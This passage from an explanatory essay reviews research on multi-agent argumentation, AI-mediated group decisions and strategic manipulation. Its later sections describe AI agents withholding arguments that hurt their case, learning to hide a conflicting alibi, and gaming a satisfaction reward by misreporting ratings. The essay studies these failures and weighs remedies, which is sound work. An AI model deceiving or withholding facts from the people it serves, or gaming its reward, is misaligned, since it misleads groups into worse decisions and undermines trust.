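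The scoring favours whichever procedure leads to agreement more often, because even an agreement that both agents would reject after pooling their arguments scores higher than no agreement. A board about to spend money on 300 cars might prefer postponing the decision to making such an agreement. The scores also depend on how many of the possible arguments exist. When more than about 80% of them did, agreements were likely to be ones that neither agent would accept after pooling, whichever procedure the agents had used. This follows from how Black and Bentley built the simulation. If every possible argument exists, each reason for an action meets an objection that appeals to the same value, and the objection wins, so no procedure can find an action that survives pooling.

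Black and Bentley's agents never lie, but they aren't fully open either. On each turn, an agent follows four steps and stops at the first one it can take:

1. Agree to an action that the other agent has argued for, if it finds that action agreeable.
2. Give an argument for an action it finds agreeable.
3. Give an argument against an action it doesn't find agreeable.
4. Pass.

An agent following these steps never mentions a fault in an action it likes. Suppose agent 1 ranks price above clean air and knows that action C is cheap but dirty. It finds C agreeable and argues that C is cheap. Agent 2 ranks clean air above price but knows nothing about C, so it agrees, and the dialogue ends. If the agents had pooled all their arguments, agent 2 would have rejected C.

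Like honest advocates, the agents that won Black and Bentley's comparison volunteer only what helps the options they favour. They do better than advocates because they can change their minds and because they accept the first option that suits both agents. A strategy that made each agent disclose the faults of its own favourite might do better still, but the experiment didn't include one.

In *Testing the Benefits of Structured Argumentation in Multi-Agent Deliberation Dialogues*, Kok, Meyer and colleagues (2012) ran a similar comparison with more realistic arguments, which contained chains of reasoning that other agents could attack at any link. They generated 1,000 decision problems and gave each agent its own goals, options and beliefs. They measured each decision by its total value to the agents.

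| Strategy | Average number of messages | Average total value of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Propose and reject options without arguing | About 14 | About 5 |
| Propose, argue and respond to arguments | About 26 | About 10 |

Arguing doubled the value of the decision and nearly doubled the number of messages. But Kok and colleagues tested a third strategy, in which agents proposed every option they knew and never rejected any. This led to decisions about as good as arguing did.

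The silent agents did badly in the table largely because they often rejected every proposal, which left no decision and a value of zero. Arguing saved some proposals from rejection, and a ban on rejecting had the same effect more simply. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that arguments helped the agents recognise better options. Kok and colleagues also defend arguing because it leaves a record of which proposals were clearly wrong, and they call for research on how to use that record. A board might well value such a record when explaining its purchase, but the simulation didn't measure that benefit.

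These agents are self-interested and argue from the beliefs the program gave them. The experiment doesn't test what happens when an agent argues from a belief it doesn't hold.

### When arguing is worth the effort

Arguing takes time, so its value depends on what the agents could do instead. *Dialogue games that agents play within a society* (Karunatillake, Jennings and colleagues, 2009) studies agents that need each other's help with tasks and have duties towards each other because of their roles. In one example, a student called Andy works on a project but doesn't know that Cindy has become its manager, so he sees no reason to do what she asks. If she tells him she is the manager, he learns about a duty he already had.

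Karunatillake and colleagues treat agents' duties to help one another as resources, because an agent can call on them to get things done. In a series of simulations, agents with incomplete knowledge of these duties performed better if they argued than if they didn't. Arguing early in an exchange was also more efficient than arguing late. But the advantage of arguing shrank as the number of duties in the society grew, probably because an agent that many others are obliged to help can turn to someone else after a refusal, while an agent with only one possible helper has to find out why that one refused.

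This only appears to conflict with Black and Bentley's results, in which arguing gained least when there were only two actions. In that simulation, having more actions to choose from doesn't make agreement easy, because an argument for one action counts as an attack on every other action. The relevant resource is the number of options everyone already accepts. A board with a dozen cars that all four members liked could pick one without discussion, but if it had four cars and no shared favourite, the members would benefit from hearing the reasons behind a refusal.

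Karunatillake and colleagues studied negotiation, in which agents can trade their claims on each other, so the result may not fully apply to agents with a shared goal. The conflicts in the society they studied also come from missing knowledge and competing duties rather than lies. If Cindy had invented her appointment, Andy would be worse off for listening to her.

### Arguing from past cases

While the agents in these simulations argue about goals and values, Santiago Ontañón and Enric Plaza designed agents that argue about facts. Each agent uses its own records of past cases to predict the answer to a new one, and gives the features on which it based the prediction. Another agent can respond with a more specific rule, or with a case from its own records that has the same features but a different outcome. The agents then reconsider. In Ontañón and Plaza's experiments, agents that argued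 this way predicted more accurately together than alone.

For the car purchase, one agent might predict that B's gearbox will last five years because the gearboxes in its own company's cars did. Another might cite a car of the same model whose gearbox failed after two years of city driving. The first agent could then limit its prediction to cars driven mostly on motorways. This narrower prediction would be more useful to the board than a vote on whether B is reliable.

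The gain comes from agents having seen different cases, which fits the earlier evidence that debates help most when the debaters have something new to show. The method relies on the cases being genuine, because one invented gearbox failure could overturn a sound prediction. It also needs recorded outcomes, which exist for how long gearboxes last, but no collection of past cases shows how much member 3's comfort should count.

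### An application to organ transplants

Pancho Tolchinsky and colleagues applied a deliberation protocol to deciding whether to transplant a particular organ into a particular patient. As Kok and colleagues describe the system, some agents argue for the transplant and others against it, but they share the goal of finding the best donor. For example, one agent might argue that a donor's medical history makes a kidney unsafe, and another that the risk is acceptable for this patient.

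A mediator agent controls the discussion by determining which messages are allowed at each point. It checks whether each argument is appropriate and how it bears on the proposal, then decides whether the transplant should go ahead. This oversight limits the harm from persuasive but irrelevant arguments, which is a sensible precaution when a mistake could kill a patient.

The system lacks much of what the eight-stage model offers because the agents discuss a single proposal. They can't suggest a different recipient or revise the question during the dialogue. By the standards of Hitchcock and colleagues, the dialogue is close to a persuasion dialogue with a shared purpose. The system also shifts the problem of neutrality from the advocates to the mediator. A skilful advocate has less influence over a mediator that rejects irrelevant arguments, but if the mediator favours one side, no other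 agent has the authority to overrule it.

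## Decision support with an agent for each member or one mediator for all

The transplant system has both advocates and a mediator, but a group can also use just one or the other. It can give each member an agent and let the agents bargain, or have a single program collect everyone's views and draft a proposal for the group. João Carneiro, Goreti Marreiros, Paulo Novais and their colleagues spent more than a decade developing the first design. The best-known example of the second is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in 2024.

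### From threats to behaviour styles

The first design started with agents that tried hard to persuade. In *An Agent-based Approach to Group Decision Simulation using Argumentation*, Marreiros, Novais and colleagues described simulated members that vote, exchange arguments and vote again until an alternative passes or time runs out. Each agent keeps a profile of the others, including their emotional state, debts of gratitude and enemies, and uses it to choose an argument and a target. The arguments range in strength from appeals to common practice to threats. For example, an agent can threaten to vote for car D, which it believes the other agent finds unacceptable, unless that agent votes for car A.

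Later versions let each member decide how assertive their agent should be. In *Defining Agents' Behaviour for Negotiation Contexts*, Carneiro, Martinho and colleagues (2015) argued against other designers' practice of copying each member's personality. They reasoned that a busy manager won't fill in a 44-item personality questionnaire, and that some personalities would give their agents an advantage. Members instead pick one of five styles taken from research on how people handle conflict.

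| Style | What the agent pursues | When a member might choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrating | Its own member's aims and the others' aims equally | The member wants a solution that satisfies everyone |
| Obliging | The others' aims before its own member's | The member knows nothing about the topic |
| Dominating | Only its own member's aims | The member is sure of being right |
| Avoiding | Neither | The member has no interest in the decision |
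| Compromising | Both, to a moderate degree | The member is moderately interested |

Members can change style during a decision. Someone new to a topic might start with avoiding, listen to the arguments, and switch to dominating after forming an opinion. Carneiro and colleagues also require that nobody win more decisions by being better at configuring the system, a requirement close to neutrality.

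### Counting supporters

An agent has a list of aims, such as getting the company to buy car C, and re-ranks them as the discussion goes on. Each aim gets a score:

score = (own rating × concern for self + share of supporters × concern for others) / (concern for self + concern for others)

The member's rating is between 0 and 1, and each concern has a value of 1, 2 or 3. In *How the ability to analyse tendencies influences decision satisfaction*, Carneiro, Martinho and colleagues (2017) pair the rating with concern for self because the rating is private, and the number of supporters with concern for others because that number is public.

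Member 2 rated car C 0.90 and car B 0.80. The table shows how member 2's agent would score the two cars with a concern of 3 for self and 1 for others, and with equal concern for both.

| Car | Supporters, out of four | Score with concerns 3 and 1 | Score with equal concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 (member 2's agent) | 0.7375 | 0.575 |
| B | 1 | 0.6625 | 0.525 |
| B | 2 | 0.7250 | 0.650 |
| B | 3 | 0.7875 | 0.775 |

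With concerns of 3 and 1, the agent stays with C when two others support B, and switches to B when the third joins them. With equal concerns, which fit the integrating style that member 2 chose, two supporters are enough. A member who picks a more selfish style therefore makes the others move first, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that members shouldn't win decisions by how they configure their agents.

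The rule makes sense because insisting on a favourite can leave a member with a worse alternative than necessary. Carneiro and colleagues describe an agent whose member rates four alternatives 0.89, 0.54, 0.34 and 0.11. The second and the fourth each need one more supporter to win. If the agent keeps asking for the first, it ends up with the fourth, when it could have had the second. An agent can avoid this by tracking the scores. When a rival alternative starts to score higher than its favourite, the agent looks for another that its member prefers to the rival and that also has a higher score, and adds it to its aims.

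But the rule counts supporters and ignores their reasons, so an option can gain support just because it already has some. Suppose all four agents weigh the two concerns equally and consider every car. A starts with two supporters, the agents of members 1 and 3, while B and C have one each. Member 2's agent scores A at 0.625 and C at 0.575, and member 4's agent scores A at 0.55 and B at 0.465, so both switch to A, which wins unanimously. Now suppose member 4's agent speaks first and persuades member 1's agent to back B. B then has two supporters, the other two agents switch to it by the same calculation, and B wins unanimously. The members' ratings are identical in both cases. An observer who saw all four agents backing B would probably overestimate its appeal, since only member 4 rated it highest.

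The rule would keep the group on D if all four agents had come to support it. Member 3 rated D at 0, but member 3's agent would score it at 0.5, because everyone supports it, and would score A at only 0.41. The other three agents would also stay with D, although every member ranked it last. The agents wouldn't reach D from these ratings, since it starts with no supporters. But if they agreed on a car and then learned something that sharply lowered its ratings, the rule could keep them from leaving it.

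A count of supporters is also a poor measure of what the others want. If three agents back B, an agent with a high concern for others can't tell from the count whether their members love B or would barely tolerate it. Some of those agents may have switched to B because of the count.

### Three decisions about the same cars

In the car study, four people rated the cars, the criteria and later each other's arguments, and their agents then negotiated. Carneiro and colleagues ran the negotiation three times with the same four people.

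| Run | What the agents had to work with | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The members' ratings of cars and criteria | B |
| 2 | The same, plus 12 written messages that every member had rated | A |
| 3 | The same messages, with only some of them rated | B |

In the first run, member 4's agent announced that it preferred car B, and the other three disagreed. Member 4's agent then privately asked member 1's agent to accept B, and it agreed. Member 1's agent won over member 2's in the same way. Finally, member 2's agent asked member 3's to accept B because more than half the participants already had, which was the only reason any agent gave for choosing a car.

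All three agreements came in private chats. Carneiro and colleagues modelled the communication on social networks, with public posts and private messages. They consider agents' ability to hold several private conversations at once an advantage over ordinary meetings. Private chats save time, but they also keep other agents from challenging a weak argument before it persuades someone.

For the second run, the members wrote messages in two threads. The first began with member 1's good experience with the assistance service from A's maker. The second was about whether fuel consumption matters more than price. Members could attack or reinforce each message and rate it on a slider. The agents can't understand the messages, so they use the ratings and each message's position in the thread.

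To decide what to say about a thread, an agent finds the message its member rated highest and follows the replies back to the start. It counts each message in favour as +1 and each attack as −1, then multiplies the values along that path. Suppose member 1 praises A's service, member 2 replies that every maker's service is good, and member 4 answers that tests of the newest models show a clear difference. If a member rates that last message highest, the product is 1 × −1 × −1 = 1, so the agent agrees with the praise and cites member 4's message as its reason. This resembles the argumentation frameworks described earlier, where an attack on an attacker defends the original argument. But here each member's ratings produce a separate verdict, and the agent traces back only from the highest-rated message, even if the member found several others persuasive.

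Carneiro and colleagues take the change from B to A as a sign that the agents used the members' arguments well. The arguments may well have helped A, since the service was new information and member 4's agent now accepted a car it had refused in the first run. But the discussion was one-sided, because no member opened a thread about B. The thread on fuel and price gave no reason to prefer A, since B uses slightly less fuel and costs €35 less. Carneiro and colleagues leave out the rule by which an agent accepts or refuses a request, so nobody can trace the change to a particular argument.

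In the third run, the agents often replied that they had no information about a message because their members hadn't rated it. Member 2's agent refused A this time, and the group returned to B. The decision therefore depended on how much time the members spent rating messages. This matters because the system is designed for busy managers, and an agent whose member rates every message can contribute much more to the discussion than one whose member rates only two between meetings.

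These are three negotiations among four people, with one run for each condition and no test of the quality of the decisions. They show that agents can pass arguments from one member to another and that the arguments may affect the result, but they can't show that this improves it.

### Simulated consensus and satisfaction

Carneiro and colleagues tested the re-ranking rule on a larger scale with simulated groups choosing a desktop monitor for an office. They first reported the simulations in *The Effect of Decision Satisfaction Prediction in Argumentation-Based Negotiation*, by Carneiro, Martinho and colleagues, and the 2017 article expands that paper and gives the same results. A program generated the agents' ratings and styles at random. Agents with the rule and agents without it used the same sets of ratings, in 100 runs for each group size.

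Consensus is the share of agents that support the most popular monitor. Satisfaction runs from −1 to 1. The table gives the averages without and with the rule, and the last two columns compare the two kinds of agent, run by run.

| Group | Consensus | Satisfaction | Same monitor came first | Satisfaction higher with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 agents, 5 monitors | 0.64 → 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.17 | 90% of runs | 96% of runs |
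| 12 agents, 10 monitors | 0.51 → 0.57 | 0.04 → 0.12 | 82% | 92% |
| 40 agents, 10 monitors | 0.40 → 0.47 | −0.09 → −0.02 | 79% | 93% |

The rise in consensus is unsurprising, since agents that give weight to the number of supporters tend to favor the same monitor. The rise in satisfaction is more surprising. In the first setting, the same monitor came first in 90% of runs and satisfaction was higher in 96%, so in at least 86% of runs the agents became more satisfied with the same monitor.

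The explanation lies in how the designers calculate satisfaction. If g is the member's rating of the group's choice and p is the member's rating of the option the agent finally chose for itself, then:

satisfaction = (2g − 1) + (1 − |2g − 1|) × (g − p)

Suppose a member rates the winning monitor 0.5 and another one 0.9. If the agent holds out for its favourite to the end, satisfaction is 0 + 1 × (0.5 − 0.9), or −0.4. If the agent switches to the winner just before the end, p becomes 0.5 and satisfaction rises to 0, even though the member's rating of the winning monitor hasn't changed. For agents with a style, the program then mixes in the other agents' average satisfaction, which rises for the same reason.

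So most of the improvement comes from agents changing which monitor they support. People may feel better about a decision they supported, as the business students in the consensus groups did, but here the agent switched, and the member might still want the other monitor. Carneiro and colleagues say the model may not matter much for finding the best solution when the choice is simple. They think it may help more in complex problems, where the two kinds of agent more often favoured different monitors, but they don't report whether members had rated the new winners higher.

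Another set of simulations shows the gap between agreement and satisfaction even on the designers' own measure. In *Including Credibility and Expertise in Group Decision-Making Process*, Carneiro, Martinho and colleagues had each agent count only the supporters that its member considered credible. The agent also gave more weight to its member's rating if the member claimed to be an expert, and to the credible supporters if not. Each setting had 200 runs, and the table again gives averages without and with the new rule.

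| Group | Consensus | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 agents, 5 monitors | 0.738 → 0.774 | 0.260 → 0.166 |
| 5 agents, 10 monitors | 0.633 → 0.683 | 0.266 → 0.199 |
| 12 agents, 5 monitors | 0.605 → 0.677 | 0.050 → 0.042 |
| 12 agents, 10 monitors | 0.559 → 0.662 | 0.094 → 0.067 |
| 40 agents, 5 monitors | 0.516 → 0.580 | −0.075 → −0.044 |
| 40 agents, 10 monitors | 0.390 → 0.574 | −0.114 → −0.073 |

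Consensus rose in all six settings, but satisfaction fell in the four with 5 or 12 agents. The drop was largest in the groups of five, which are closest in size to a company board. The simulations also can't show whether listening to credible colleagues leads to better choices, because the program assigned credibility at random. In a real group, members would presumably trust people who know about monitors.

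In *Predicting Satisfaction*, Carneiro, Saraiva and colleagues justify relying on satisfaction by pointing out that nobody can measure the quality of a decision just after a group has made it, because its consequences haven't happened yet. What the members think of it is the best available indicator. They built a fuller model of satisfaction that includes expectations and emotions, and tested it with 43 people who made a joint decision over five rounds. They report that it predicted the participants' satisfaction very accurately, and that in some cases it judged a participant's view of the decision better than the participant did. The second claim is worrying, because a model can't fail a test if its designers side with it when participants disagree with it.

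Random simulations could have used a more direct measure. The program stores every agent's rating of every monitor, so it could compare the winning monitor with the one that has the highest total rating or the best result for the worst-off member. *Arguing with behavior influence* (Carneiro, Martinho and colleagues, 2019), from the same research group, again reports higher consensus and satisfaction, for agents with behaviour styles compared with agents without them. Evidence that the styles lead groups to choose alternatives their members rate higher would be more useful.

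### The Habermas Machine

A single mediator avoids much of this bargaining. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) described one in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that people can reach agreement through free and rational discussion. It works like this:

1. Each member privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
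2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts a number of statements that might express the group's common ground.
3. A second model, trained on people's past judgements of such statements, predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects a statement.
5. The members criticise this statement, and the mediator uses their criticisms to draft and select a revised one.
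6. The members judge the result.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares the drafts in pairs. If one draft would beat every other by majority vote, it wins. The order in which members speak doesn't matter at this step, so a draft can't win by being the first to gather a second supporter. But rankings don't show how strongly members feel. If the rule had to choose among the board's four cars, A and B would tie, because two members prefer A and two prefer B. Member 3 barely distinguishes between them, but that preference would count as much as any other.

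More than 5,700 people in the UK took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those written by human mediators 56% of the time, and found them clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within the groups was about 8 percentage points higher after the discussions. The statements also took account of dissenting opinions as well as the majority's. Tessler and colleagues obtained similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly representative of the UK population.

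A 56% preference is a modest lead. The human mediators were lay participants, so the comparison is weak evidence about how the machine would fare against professionals. The members also communicated through the machine instead of talking to each other. This keeps a loud member from dominating the discussion, but also prevents members from asking each other what they meant.

### Endorsement and quality

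Like the persuaders described earlier, the Habermas Machine selects texts that people are likely to endorse. Unlike an advocate, it doesn't promote a particular car, and it needs a statement that several people will support. A statement that exaggerated the importance of price to please member 2 would lose support from the others. This gives some protection against favouring one member, as long as the second model predicts everybody's rankings equally well.

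It gives much less protection against a mistake that the members share. If all four believed that A's maker had the best service, a statement repeating this would score well even if it was false. The researchers acknowledge that the machine can't check facts.

A draft can also win endorsement by being vague. All four board members want a diesel and care about fuel consumption, so all four could endorse a statement that the company should buy an economical diesel. Cars A and B both fit that description, so the board would be no closer to a decision. In a debate about the voting age, a statement of common ground may be worth having even if it settles nothing. But a board that has to place an order could prevent vague drafts by requiring each one to name a car and its price.

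Members' own knowledge is the main thing keeping endorsement tied to quality in this design, and they can use it in the criticism stage. Someone who knows about the city's diesel ban can object to the draft, and the mediator can add the ban to the next version. There is some evidence that people notice when a draft leaves out their opinions. In an earlier study, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker and colleagues secretly left out some members' opinions when drafting a statement, and those members were more likely to reject it. But a member can't object to the omission of a fact she doesn't know. A group could reduce this risk by having someone check the claims in each draft before members judge it, and by comparing its decisions with later outcomes.

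Requiring everyone to back one statement may also hide disagreement. In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia develop a method for producing a short list of statements that represents the range of opinions in proportion to how many people hold them. They tested it with GPT-4o on opinions about city improvements and on reviews of medicines. A board would learn from such a list that its members are split between A and B, and why, but it would still have to choose.

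Other researchers have started to combine the two designs. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025), Jarrett and colleagues trained language models to stand in for individual members in a procedure for finding consensus. They count an agent as a good representative if the procedure leads to the same outcome with the agent as it would with the member. This standard doesn't reward an agent for winning more often than its member would, which is an advantage over training it to persuade. But a faithful agent also repeats its member's mistakes. If member 2 objects to B because of its price and has never worked out the fuel savings, the agent should make the same objection.

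## Lying and withholding in cooperative procedures

The main objection to cooperative deliberation is that participants in a cooperative procedure may not cooperate. Most of the protocols and mediators described so far depend on members stating their preferences honestly and sharing what they know, but a member can sometimes get a better result by doing neither. An agent that represents its member faithfully will pass on the member's lies along with the member's mistakes.

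### Misreported ratings

In the car purchase, one false rating is enough to change the decision.

| Standard | Honest result | False rating | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of ratings | B wins, 2.83 to 2.78 | Member 1 gives B 0.70 instead of 0.80 | A wins, 2.78 to 2.73 |
| Lowest rating | A wins, 0.57 to 0.55 | Member 4 gives A 0.50 instead of 0.60 | B wins, 0.55 to 0.50 |

By lying, member 1 gets a car worth 0.86 instead of 0.80, while the other three members lose 0.11 in total. Changing the formula doesn't help much, because the same false rating also makes A win if the group multiplies the ratings, or if it rescales each member's ratings to run from 0 to 1 before adding them.

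These lies are small because A and B are so close, but larger ones would also work. Under the sum, a member who gives A a 1 and B a 0 can outweigh B's lead of almost a full point among the other three, even if that member hardly cares which car wins. Under the worst-off standard, any member can rule out a car by rating it 0. If member 4 rated A 0 and member 1 retaliated by rating B 0, C would win with a lowest rating of 0.20. Both liars would then be worse off than if everyone had told the truth.

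An agent could learn to lie like this without anyone teaching it to deceive. Rewarding each agent for its own member's satisfaction gives it a reason to propose compromises, but it also gives member 1's agent a reason to lie, because the reward is 0.86 for the lie and only 0.80 for the truth. Rewarding every agent for the group's total satisfaction would remove that reason. But if the program calculated the total from the agents' own reports, the agents could increase their reward by giving every car a 1.

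### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

No ordinary voting rule can rule out such lies entirely. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved this independently in the 1970s. Their theorem concerns rules that meet three conditions:

- The rule picks one winner from the members' rankings, without using chance.
- At least three alternatives can win.
- Members may rank the alternatives in any order.

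Any such rule either makes one member a dictator, whose favourite always wins, or sometimes lets a member get a better result by submitting a false ranking. The handbook chapter *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* calls this "manipulation", using the word as a technical term that doesn't imply wrongdoing.

The board's choice among four cars meets these conditions, except that the members give ratings instead of rankings. Using ratings doesn't avoid the voting result, because *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) derives it from a more general theorem about games that also covers ratings.

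If only two cars can win, a majority vote is safe from lying, because a false vote can only help the car the voter likes less. Other rules for choosing between two cars may not be safe. Member 1's lie involves only A and B, so it would work even if C and D didn't exist. A majority vote between A and B would leave the board tied. If the board first used ratings to cut four cars to two, members could lie in their ratings.

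The theorem implies that somebody will sometimes have a reason to lie, but not how often, or whether members will notice the opportunity. It also assumes that members may want different things. If all four sincerely wanted the car with the highest total satisfaction, nobody would gain by distorting the sum. The theorem covers only lies about preferences, not an agent hiding a fact.

### Hiding an argument

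Suppose agent 1 wants the group to accept argument a. Argument b attacks a, c attacks b, and d attacks c.

| Argument | Who knows it | If all are disclosed | If agent 1 hides d |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: Buy A, because its maker has the best service | Agent 1 | Rejected | Accepted |
| b: The maker is closing its garages near us | Agent 2 | Accepted | Rejected |
| c: A newspaper says the maker has dropped that plan | Agent 3 | Rejected | Accepted |
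| d: The maker has since confirmed the closures | Agent 1 | Accepted | Not disclosed |

When agent 1 hides d, nothing attacks the newspaper report, so the report defeats the objection and the group buys A. Agent 1 has said nothing false, and agent 3 has helped it by honestly repeating outdated news.

This example has the same structure as one in *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, by Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé. They look for conditions that make the procedure strategy-proof, meaning that no agent can gain by hiding or inventing an argument. In their setting, each agent wants only to get one particular argument accepted, and a program decides which arguments to accept by computing the grounded extension, as described at the start.

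An agent may have a reason to hide an argument if an odd number of attacks leads from it to the argument the agent wants accepted, because the first can then harm the second. If the number is even, the first defends the second. Argument d is three attacks away from a, so it can harm a. Rahwan and colleagues prove that if no agent knows an argument that can harm its own case in this way, each agent does at least as well by disclosing everything as by hiding something, whatever the others do.

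The condition would hold here if agent 2, rather than agent 1, knew d, because agent 2 wants b accepted and d defends b. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If agent 1 could also prove that another garage nearby will honour the maker's service contract, that would defeat b directly, and the group would accept a even if agent 1 disclosed d.

The condition is hard to meet in practice because it requires that no agent know anything that could harm its own case, even through arguments that other agents raise. The agent that has researched car A most thoroughly, for example, is also the most likely to know its faults.

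Rahwan and colleagues first assume that an outside verifier can check whether an agent has grounds for an argument, and that agents caught inventing one must leave. Without a verifier, they need a second condition, that an agent couldn't defend its case with an invented argument. Argument c violates this condition because agent 1 could have invented the newspaper report if agent 3 hadn't mentioned it. A language model can write a rebuttal to almost any objection, so this condition will rarely hold in an open discussion.

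### Agents that learn what to hide

In the master's thesis *Multi-Agent Learning of Strategies in Abstract Argumentation Mechanisms*, Nemer (2009) tested whether agents discover on their own the value of hiding arguments. The agents played five games before a simulated judge, for up to 200,000 rounds, using two learning methods. They could hide arguments but not invent them, and earned points mainly for arguments the judge accepted.

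| Game | Was full disclosure always at least as good as hiding? | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents with one argument each, which attack each other | Yes | To disclose nearly always |
| A lawyer and a prosecutor, each with two arguments that attack each other | No | To disclose one argument or the other, but not both |
| A lawyer and a prosecutor disputing when a robbery took place | For the prosecutor only | The lawyer hid one argument about half the time |
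| A couple choosing between football and ballet | Yes | To disclose everything in 55% to 63% of rounds |
| Two defence lawyers with incompatible alibis, and a prosecutor | For the prosecutor only | One lawyer hid an alibi |

In the last game, one lawyer can prove that the accused was at his brother's house, and the other can prove that the accused was in the park, where he witnessed the murder. The alibis contradict each other, so the defence fails if both lawyers disclose them. One lawyer therefore learned to stay quiet, and the judge accepted the other's alibi without finding out about the conflicting evidence.

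Nemer counts this game among those in which agents have no reason to hide anything, because neither lawyer has an argument that directly attacks another of their own. But the first alibi attacks the second, the second attacks the prosecutor's claim of guilt, and that claim attacks the plea for release. Because this chain has an odd number of attacks, the condition in Rahwan and colleagues fails, and the agents' behaviour is unsurprising.

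Hiding an argument can also help everyone. Nemer ran a second version of the game about the couple, in which scores depended on where the couple ended up. If both disclosed all their objections, the objections defeated both plans and they stayed at home, the outcome both liked least. With one of the learning methods, the husband learned not to mention that his ex-wife would be at the ballet, so the couple went to it.

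These are small games, and the agents played each one many thousands of times, whereas a board buys its cars once. But a company that supplies agents to many boards could give them that much practice.

### Facts that nobody mentions

Honest groups also miss facts. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the hidden profile, a task in which each member of a group holds part of the evidence. As Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Consilience*, the facts that everyone knows favour a plausible but inferior option, while the facts that only one member knows show, once pooled, that another option is better. They also cite a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that groups given this task talk much more about the facts they share than about those they don't, and are less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone has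 all the evidence.

Part of the reason may be that a fact known to more members has more chances to be mentioned. If each of four members has an independent 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, the group will hear a fact that all four know 76% of the time, and a fact that only one knows 30% of the time.

Toma and Butera (2009), in *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information*, gave groups of three a hidden profile under cooperative or competitive conditions. Competing members withheld more of the facts that only they knew, were more reluctant to abandon their first preference, and made worse decisions than cooperating members. A second experiment replicated these results and linked the behaviour to mistrust.

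The researchers attributed the worse decisions to members' reluctance to change their minds rather than to the withheld facts. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between the two conditions, because the researchers did not control how willing each person was to change their mind. But it suggests that forcing competitors to disclose everything might not be enough to prevent worse decisions.

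Language models have trouble with hidden profiles even when they have no reason to compete. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built 65 such tasks for *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. In one, four agents choose where to send people during a disaster. One knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire is blocking the truck. The agents can rule out the bridge and the tunnel only by combining these facts, which leaves the road up the hill.

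Across 15 models, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The best group, made up of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents, reached 67.1%. On three of the tasks, groups of people chose correctly 38.5% of the time after discussion, while people with all the facts did so 60.4% of the time.

On three tasks, GPT-4.1 agents prompted to cooperate reached 20% to 24% accuracy, about the same as in ordinary discussion. Telling the agents that they might have different information raised accuracy to 37%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 47%, still well below the 73% that agents reached with all the facts. Li and colleagues then changed the procedure itself, using 18 tasks.

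| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises what the others have disclosed | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents exchange facts and doubts, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| The program discloses everything each agent knows | 92.6% | 98.2% |

In the third procedure, each agent twice had to give one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarised the evidence and voted. The procedure worked well even though nobody told the agents that their information differed. It is close to what the Inform stage in the eight-stage model is supposed to achieve, but it requires a minimum contribution from each agent.

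With forced disclosure, the agents reached the right answer almost as soon as they had the facts, unlike the competing people in Toma and Butera. The agents had no stake in any option, whereas those people had a reason to stick to their first choice, which may explain the difference. An agent that represents a board member with a favourite car is more like those people, so the figures of 80% and above may be too optimistic for a real group. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may share facts more readily.

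### Remedies and what they cost

Requiring checkable evidence protects a group against invented facts, but not against hidden ones. Agent 1 couldn't make up a newspaper report, but it could still keep d to itself. With software agents, the group can copy everything in each agent's files into the discussion, as Li and colleagues did. This adds reading time and can reveal confidential information, such as prices that a member promised a supplier not to disclose. It also misses any fact that a member has kept from their own agent. A strict rule about evidence would also exclude useful knowledge that nobody has written down, such as a mechanic's warning about a gearbox.

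No document can prove how much a member likes a car, but payments can give members a reason to rate honestly. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, each member pays the amount that the others lose because of that member's ratings. Suppose that 0.01 on the rating scale is worth €100 to every member. If all four are honest, B wins. Without member 4's ratings, A would have won by 0.03, so member 4 pays €300 for a result worth €800 to member 4. The others pay nothing. If member 1 lies to make A win, the other three lose a total of 0.11, so member 1 pays €1,100 for an improvement worth only €600.

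However, the mechanism requires members to put a price on their satisfaction, and €300 may matter much more to one member than to another. Returning the money to the members can give them a new reason to lie. The mechanism also doesn't stop members from lying together. If members 1 and 3 both gave A a 1 and B a 0, A would win and neither would pay anything, because A would still have won if either one of them had been absent.

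A group can also choose a rule that reduces the gain from lying. If it draws one member at random and buys that member's favourite, nobody has a reason to misreport their favourite. But the board would then have a one in four chance of buying C, which member 3 rated 0.20, and average total satisfaction would fall from 2.83 to 2.62.

A rule with fewer drawbacks works when members disagree only about a single number, such as the budget per car, and each wants the result as close as possible to their own figure. The group can take the second-lowest of the four figures. If the members want to spend €20,000, €22,000, €25,000 and €30,000, the budget is €22,000, and the member who wants €30,000 can't raise it by asking for €50,000. The rule doesn't work for choosing among cars that differ in price, fuel use, comfort and service.

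Some rules leave members a reason to lie but make a useful lie hard to find. Maher shows in *Resistance to Corruption of Strategic Argumentation* that disputes settled by the grounded extension resist collusion and espionage because a way to profit from either is similarly hard to work out. This difficulty offers little protection in a small dispute. An agent with ten arguments has only 1,024 possible sets to disclose, and a computer can try them all if it knows the other side's arguments.

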